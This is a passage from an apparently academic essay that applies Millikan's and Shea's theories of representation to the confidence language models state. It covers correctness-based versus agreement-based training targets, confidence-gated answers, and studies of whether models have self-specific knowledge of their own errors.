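But each reward program's job is to produce a reward that improves later reports, and it does this just as well when the reported number is wrong. It doesn't depend on the number matching anything, just as a teacher marking a geography test doesn't depend on the pupils' answers to find out where Canberra is. On Millikan's theory, the reward program therefore gives the report no content. Training does give the mechanism that produces the report the function of matching correctness in one case and agreement in the other.

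Shea's theory leads to the same conclusion for a similar reason. Training has stabilised the outcome of matching the target, so matching it can be a task function of the model. But the stated number is itself that outcome, as the unread probe's output was, so matching the target doesn't give the number content.

### People who read the report

Most people who read a stated confidence want to know whether to rely on the answer. Suppose a reader is scored like the bird classifier's gate, gaining 1 point for each correct answer she uses and losing 2 for each wrong one. If the model learned to report agreement, and only 70% of the answers it marks 0.9 are correct, each of those answers she uses earns 0.1 points on average, instead of the 0.7 it would earn if 90% were correct.

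On Millikan's theory, the stated confidence represents how likely the answer is to be correct, whichever way the developers trained it, because the user needs that probability to match her decisions to the risk. Shea's theory gives the same result because correctness directly explains her success, while agreement among the model's answers helps her only because consistent answers are more often correct. Both theories therefore count a stated confidence of 0.9 as false when the true figure is 70%, even if it matches the rate of agreement perfectly.

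Other readers, such as the manager of a help desk, may want to know whether two customers who ask the same question will get the same answer. If she keeps using the number because it predicts this, it represents agreement for her on both theories, and 0.9 is accurate for Sydney. Liu and colleagues say that whether to prioritize agreement or correctness depends on the application. The choice of target affects which readers the number is useful to, but not what each of them needs to know.

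### The model's later steps

A model can also use the confidence it reports. In Damani and colleagues' format, the model states its confidence at the end of the response, so it writes nothing afterward that could depend on it. Liu and colleagues have the model state a confidence after every sentence, so an early number could affect later sentences, though they don't test this. Their model also reads its numbers when it rates them. That rating may be a metarepresentation, since it is about whether the stated numbers are right. But it can be accurate even when the numbers are wrong, so the rating step, like the reward program, doesn't require them to be true.

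Engineers can add steps that use the model's stated confidence. Suppose a model searches the web whenever its stated confidence is below 0.8, and the engineers keep this step because it leads to more correct answers. The number then represents correctness for the search step, and 0.9 for the wrong answer "Sydney" is an error that makes the model skip the search that would have corrected it. Now suppose the model instead uses the number to decide when to stop sampling, and the engineers keep this step because it usually returns the answer that ten samples would have favoured, with less computation. For this step the number represents agreement among samples, and 0.9 for "Sydney" is accurate. Millikan's and Shea's theories both imply these conclusions, whatever the stated confidence was originally trained to match.

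The training target can still determine whether a later step works. A program might sample ten answers and weight each vote by its stated confidence. If stated confidence equals the share of samples that agree, nine votes for Sydney total 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 and one vote for Canberra totals 0.1. The answer with the most votes always wins, as it would if all votes counted equally. Stated confidence adds nothing to this program's success, so neither theory can derive a content for it from that success.

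Damani and colleagues found that weighting votes by stated confidence improved accuracy, averaged over seven collections, so their model's reports probably carried information about correctness that the number of votes didn't. Some of the gain may have occurred because, with only a few samples, the reports could indicate the model's usual answer better than the vote count does. Zhang and colleagues got a similar result with GPT-4.1 nano. Weighting 16 votes by a confidence score from 0 to 10 raised accuracy from 73.1% to 78.3%, but the prompt for the unweighted votes didn't ask for confidence, which may account for part of the difference.

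Shea's and Millikan's theories differ on what the report represents when a later step combines it with other evidence, as they did for the gate with two signals. Suppose the model gives an answer only if it reports high confidence and a search finds a source that supports the answer. If the report tracks agreement, then agreement is what it represents on Shea's theory, while Millikan's theory leaves its content unclear.

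### What the words mean

Readers already know what "I'm 90% sure it's Sydney" means, so it may seem odd to look for the sentence's meaning in a model's training. If a restaurant rewarded a waiter for saying "fresh" whenever the word helped to sell fish, the word would still have its ordinary meaning.

This is right about the words. On Millikan's theory, their meaning comes from past use, as with the ratings in Kumaran's experiments, so a few thousand training questions don't change it. Shea's theory allows for other sources of content, so it can leave the meaning of public words to another account.

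The English phrase "I'm 90% sure" doesn't clearly favour either target, however. It describes the speaker's state of mind, and a person who is firmly mistaken can say it sincerely, but it also encourages the listener to rely on the answer. A prompt can stress either target. Zhang and colleagues asked how likely the answer was to be true, while Liu and colleagues asked how certain the model was internally.

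Liu and colleagues also tried several instructions in early training runs with Llama 3.1. The score for agreement between stated and intrinsic confidence was 0.63 when the instruction described the confidence number in terms of correctness. It was only slightly higher, at 0.65, when the instruction was to ignore correctness and consider only the model's certainty. A longer description of self-awareness, with a scale explaining the numbers, raised it to 0.72.

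Changing the training target can change what a model's internal state represents, even when the words it writes keep their meaning. Before the model writes "0.9", some internal state must determine which number it will write. The consumer of that state is the mechanism that writes the number, and in training this mechanism succeeded when the number matched the target. On Millikan's theory, the state in a model trained by Damani and colleagues therefore represents how likely the answer is to be correct, while in a model trained by Liu and colleagues it mainly represents how far other samples would agree with the answer. Shea's theory gives the same result, provided that the state's correlation with the target directly explains why the number matched it.

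A model trained on correctness could first estimate the agreement among its own answers and then use that estimate to predict whether it is right. Shea's theory would assign agreement as the content of the earlier state and correctness as the content of the later one. Similarly, under the mixed reward of Liu and colleagues, if one state tracks agreement, another tracks correctness, and the model combines them to choose its confidence number, each state can have its own content. If the model chooses the number from a single state, that state's content is a blend of twelve parts agreement to one part correctness.

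Engineers can also correct the words without retraining the state when a model states 90% confidence in answers that are correct only 70% of the time. If the state accurately represents agreement, retraining it could damage the step that uses it to decide when to stop sampling. A program could instead change "90%" to "70%" before anyone reads it.

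## Whether a model's confidence is about that model

A language model can give well-calibrated confidence just by recognising which questions are hard. Questions that are hard for one model are mostly hard for others, so confidence based on difficulty would describe another model's answers about as well as the first model's. A signal about the reliability of a model's own states should carry information about that model's errors that an observer couldn't get from the question or from another model.

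### A test for self-specific information

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions. Both are right on 600, both are wrong on 200, only A is right on 100, and only B is right on the other 100. A's confidence signal is "high" when a question looks easy. That includes all the questions both models get right, none of the questions both get wrong, and half of each group of 100.

The signal is "high" for 650 of A's 700 right answers and for 50 of its 300 wrong ones, an AUROC of 0.88. It predicts B's errors equally well, so the 0.88 alone is not good evidence of self-knowledge. On the 200 questions where the models differ, the signal's AUROC for A's errors is only 0.5.

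If a model has no randomness, the question and the model's weights together determine its answer, so "from the question" must mean "without running the model". Difficulty must also be defined relative to some group. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* uses a population of solvers, whereas confidence belongs to one model and its response.

### Predicting one's own errors and another model's

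In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) compared two models with the same design but different training texts. They trained each model to predict, from a trivia question alone, whether it would know the answer. The first model's average prediction was 0.463 on the 650 questions that only it got right, and 0.408 on the 826 that only the second got right. The second model's averages on the same two sets of questions were 0.409 and 0.477.

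A single ranking by difficulty can't easily produce these opposite orders. But each model had trained on its own record of right and wrong answers, so it could have learned which topics it was good at, just as an outsider could from the same record. Kadavath and colleagues therefore also trained each model on the other's record. Both models predicted the first model's errors equally well (an AUROC of 0.863), but the second model predicted its own errors somewhat better than the first model predicted them (0.872 against 0.846).

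*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) found no such advantage in two larger models. From the question alone, Llama3-70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's with 78.2%. However, Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate. When the models could also read the answers, Qwen judged both its own and Llama's more accurately than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the correct answers.

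Another result is stronger evidence that models' errors have much in common. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models, including its own. It then predicted its own errors with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 when it had trained only on its own answers. The extra examples described other models, so they could help only through what the models share. In a related test, removing the answering model's name from the prompt lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847.

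Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that this overlap in which questions models get right can hide information specific to each model. Pairs of the models they studied were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. They trained probes to predict a model's success from its own activations or another model's, given only the question. Over all questions, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. On questions that only one of the two models got right, they predicted success better in all nine combinations of model and factual question set, but not in mathematics.

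After Ashuach and colleagues added a larger model to the comparison, the advantage was small, between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC averaged over layers. Their figures imply that probes of a model's own activations reached an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions. The method also handicaps the probe that predicts model A's success from model B's activations. Anything in those activations that signals B's own success helps the probe when the two models agree but misleads it when they disagree. Some of the advantage may therefore come from self-specific information in B rather than in A. The advantage still suggests that networks carry a little self-specific information about facts, and it appeared at depths where models plausibly retrieve facts.

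### Twenty models and one scale of difficulty

Probes measure the information in a model's activations, which may include more than its answers express. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could solve problems from six benchmarks, and compared the replies with the models' results on those problems. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, academic subjects, law, mathematics (two benchmarks) and scientific programming.

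Two models can rank questions identically by confidence but give different yes-or-no replies because they draw the line at different points. One might say yes to 80 of 100 questions, and the other to 40 of those 80 and no others. The ordinary correlation between their replies would then be only 0.41. Moran and Whiting therefore used tetrachoric correlation, which treats each reply as a hidden level of confidence compared with a threshold, and which would be close to 1 in this example. They then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying scales that could account for the correlations among all the models.

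On general knowledge, one scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence. The models mostly ranked the questions similarly by difficulty but differed in how readily they answered yes. One scale also dominated, though less strongly, for academic subjects and law. There was no single scale for mathematics and programming, but those data violated the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat the results as exploratory.

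They also asked whether the more confident of two models was more likely to be right. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if differences in confidence always match differences in performance and 0 if the two are unrelated. It averaged 0.037 for general knowledge and 0.025 for the harder mathematics set. This weak relationship disappeared among models of similar overall accuracy.

The other mathematics set was an exception, with an average effect of 0.072 that persisted among equally accurate models. The effect came mainly from pairs in which only one model was trained to reason step by step. Reasoning models often solved the problem before saying whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, because they are looking for an ability to judge one's capabilities without using them. The owner of a gate would have no reason to exclude such cases, since attempting the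 problem provides good evidence about that model's answer.

Another comparison was between two ways of predicting one model's success. The first used the share of yes replies when that model was asked the same confidence question 20 times. The second used the share of all the models that said yes when each was asked once.

| Questions | Model | AUROC from its own replies | AUROC from all models' replies |
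|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| Academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| Harder mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| Programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |

The group usually predicted a model's success better than the model did. The model's own replies might still add information, because a weaker predictor can improve a stronger one. A direct test would check whether adding the model's own replies to the group's improves the prediction. The main analysis also used a single yes or no per question, which hides differences in degree that a number might reveal.

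### Confidence that identifies the model

A signal can carry information about a model without carrying information about the model's errors. Moran and Whiting found that models that answered yes unusually often on one benchmark tended to do so on others, but that answering yes more often was a poor guide to accuracy.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) found a similar pattern in numerical ratings. Six models matched three handwritten exam answers to the writers' ages and genders, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 62.4 (standard deviation 12.6) and DeepSeek V4 averaged 88.0 (standard deviation 5.2). If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a random DeepSeek rating is higher than a random GPT rating about 97% of the time. But higher ratings correlated with correct matches only for Claude Fable 5, and only weakly (0.12), while for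 three other models they correlated with wrong matches.

Lee concludes that stated confidence predicts which model produced it far more reliably than it predicts whether the answer is correct. Lee used only three texts, so this may not hold for other tasks, and didn't formally test how well the ratings identify the models. The result still shows why a test for self-specific information has to compare right and wrong answers from the same model.

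### Evidence for limited self-knowledge

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested models without asking them to report their confidence. In its Delegate Game, a model could answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate whose earlier results it had seen. A model with access to its own confidence should keep the questions it is likely to get right.

Ackerman measured how strongly a model's decision to answer a question, rather than delegate it to a teammate, correlated with having answered the same question correctly in an earlier test, after controlling for cues such as topic and length. The correlation was at most 0.3 for any model on any of the four question sets. When Ackerman replaced correctness with the uncertainty in the model's earlier answer probabilities, the best model's correlation was nearly 0.5. These two correlations correspond to about 9%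 and 25% of the variation that the cues left unexplained. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough to score higher than it would have by either answering every question or delegating every question, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the sets. Newer models generally had higher correlations, and the newest in the study dated from August 2025.

These results show that something beyond the measured cues guides the decision, but the main analysis didn't control for other models' errors. A question can be hard for every language model without being long or belonging to a difficult topic. Adding other models' results as a control would show how much of the 0.3 is specific to the model itself.

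Ackerman's Second Chance Game tested whether models can anticipate their own answers. Each model received a message saying that its earlier answer, which it couldn't see, was wrong and that it should give a different one. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 changed their answers more often than when they were told only that the earlier answer had been lost. Random guessing, choosing implausible options and adding noise couldn't explain the difference. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

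Studies of whether models can predict their own behaviour, rather than their errors, also conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its choices help others predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models do, even stronger models. But in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict each other's behaviour as well as their own. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that a model's behaviour correlated better with the average of other models' predictions about themselves (0.35) than with the model's own predictions about itself (0.24).

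### What a gate needs from a difficulty signal

On present evidence, models' confidence depends much more on shared difficulty than on information specific to each model, but it doesn't follow that the confidence represents difficulty. Suppose engineers give model A a gate that releases its answer only when the signal is "high", again scoring 1 for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one. Releasing every answer would score 700 − 600 = 100, while the gate scores 650 − 100 = 550, so the engineers keep the gate.

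On both theories, "high" means that the answer is correct, as it did for the bird classifier's gate. For Millikan, this is because the gate scored points only when A was right. For Shea, it is because difficulty explains the score only when combined with the fact that A usually gets easy-looking questions right. On 50 of the questions marked "high", only B was right. The signal was therefore false on those questions, even though its values depended on difficulty and would have been the same for B.

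On Shea's theory, a signal represents difficulty when the system uses difficulty as a separate step. Suppose a company estimates each question's difficulty from 0 to 1 and uses this estimate for two models. The weaker model answers when the estimate is below 0.3, and the stronger one answers when it is below 0.7. A value of 0.5 can't mean "the answer will be right" for both models. To explain why both thresholds work, we need the estimate's correlation with difficulty and each threshold's correlation with its model's ability. The estimate therefore represents difficulty, and only the result of comparing it with a threshold represents that a particular model will be right.

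Moran and Whiting's shared scale and separate thresholds would fit this arrangement. But their factor analysis compares models with one another, so it doesn't show that any single model contains one state for difficulty and another for its own ability.

Content about a particular model doesn't require introspection either. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) bases part of a model's confidence on how often it was right on 50 similar past questions that it had answered with similar stated confidence. Another model's record usually worked nearly as well, but it failed where the two models' errors differed. A model's own record therefore carries information specific to that model, which is available to anyone who keeps the record.

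### Why this is not yet a metarepresentation

An answer is a representation, so a signal that means "A's answer is correct" seems to meet Shea's condition for a metarepresentation, which is that its correctness must concern another representation's content. But when the signal comes before the answer and depends only on the question, the gate's success also fits the content "A will succeed at this". This second content concerns an ability and an outcome, like an animal's sense that it can jump a gap. The two contents are true on the same occasions, so neither the gate's history nor its score gives a reason to prefer the one that mentions what an answer represents.

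A reward prediction error is different, because it improves an estimate only through its relation to what that estimate represents. The Second Chance Game also comes closer to requiring a metarepresentation, since success depends on which answer the model would have given. But a state that represents which answer to avoid doesn't have to represent how reliable that answer is.

Self-specific information wouldn't be enough by itself to make a signal represent the content of a model's states. Suppose a computer makes more errors when its processor overheats. A temperature sensor would carry information about that computer's errors that couldn't be obtained from the question or from another computer, but it would represent heat, not the content of any state. Steyvers and Peters write that human confidence is usually thought to rest on a second-order representation, a separate evaluation of the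 internal representations behind a response. They suggest that language models may not form one unless their design includes it or a prompt asks for it.

### Changing the model and keeping the questions

To separate a question's difficulty from a model's own ability, researchers could damage the model's knowledge and ask the same questions again. The change has to be inside the model, because another system could also read any information added to the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues added information this way when they asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Their model's estimate of its chance of knowing the answer rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

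Suppose a model answers 500 history questions and 500 biology questions, with 80% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.8 in each subject. Researchers then damage its knowledge of history, but not of biology, so that its history accuracy falls to 30%. Its confidence should stay near 0.8 in both subjects if it represents how difficult the questions are in general, but should fall to about 0.3 in history alone if it represents this model's ability to answer them. If confidence falls equally in both subjects, the damage may have disrupted the confidence mechanism.

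*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) shows that damage of this size is possible. Disabling parts of Llama-2 models reduced their accuracy on unchanged world-history questions from about 0.7 to between 0.20 and 0.27. For the confidence test, researchers would have to remove the knowledge without also training the signal, which rules out training the model to say "I don't know". They should also leave the confidence readout unchanged, since retraining it on the damaged model's errors would supply the missing information from outside.

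A model may also contain information about damage that it can't use. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) reduced the precision of models' weights, a common way to save memory. The models couldn't reliably report the change, although a probe could identify the level of precision almost perfectly from the early and middle layers. But the researchers asked the models about their weights rather than about particular answers. A model could lose confidence in its answers about history without being able to report what had happened to it.

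A useful companion experiment would be to teach the model the answers to obscure questions by changing its weights. Its confidence signal on those questions should rise if the signal represents this model's ability, but stay low if it represents question difficulty. A rise limited to the questions the model had learned to answer would be hard to explain as general damage to the confidence mechanism.

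If confidence stayed at 0.8 after the damage, a gate with a threshold of two thirds would keep releasing history answers, and its score on them would fall from 200 to −550. On both theories, a single signal that got its content from the gate's earlier success would misrepresent the damaged model's chance of being right. On Shea's theory, a separate difficulty signal would still be accurate.

Even a selective fall in confidence would not show whether the signal concerns an ability or the content of a particular state. Researchers could test this by keeping the question and the model's knowledge fixed and changing only the activations that carry its answer, as in the steering experiments. If they changed the encoded answer from "Canberra" to "Sydney" before the model wrote anything, a signal about its general ability to answer should stay the same, while a signal about the content of that state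 should fall. For the signal to represent that the state is unreliable, some consumer would also have to benefit from this dependence, for example by discarding "Sydney" and trying to retrieve the answer again.
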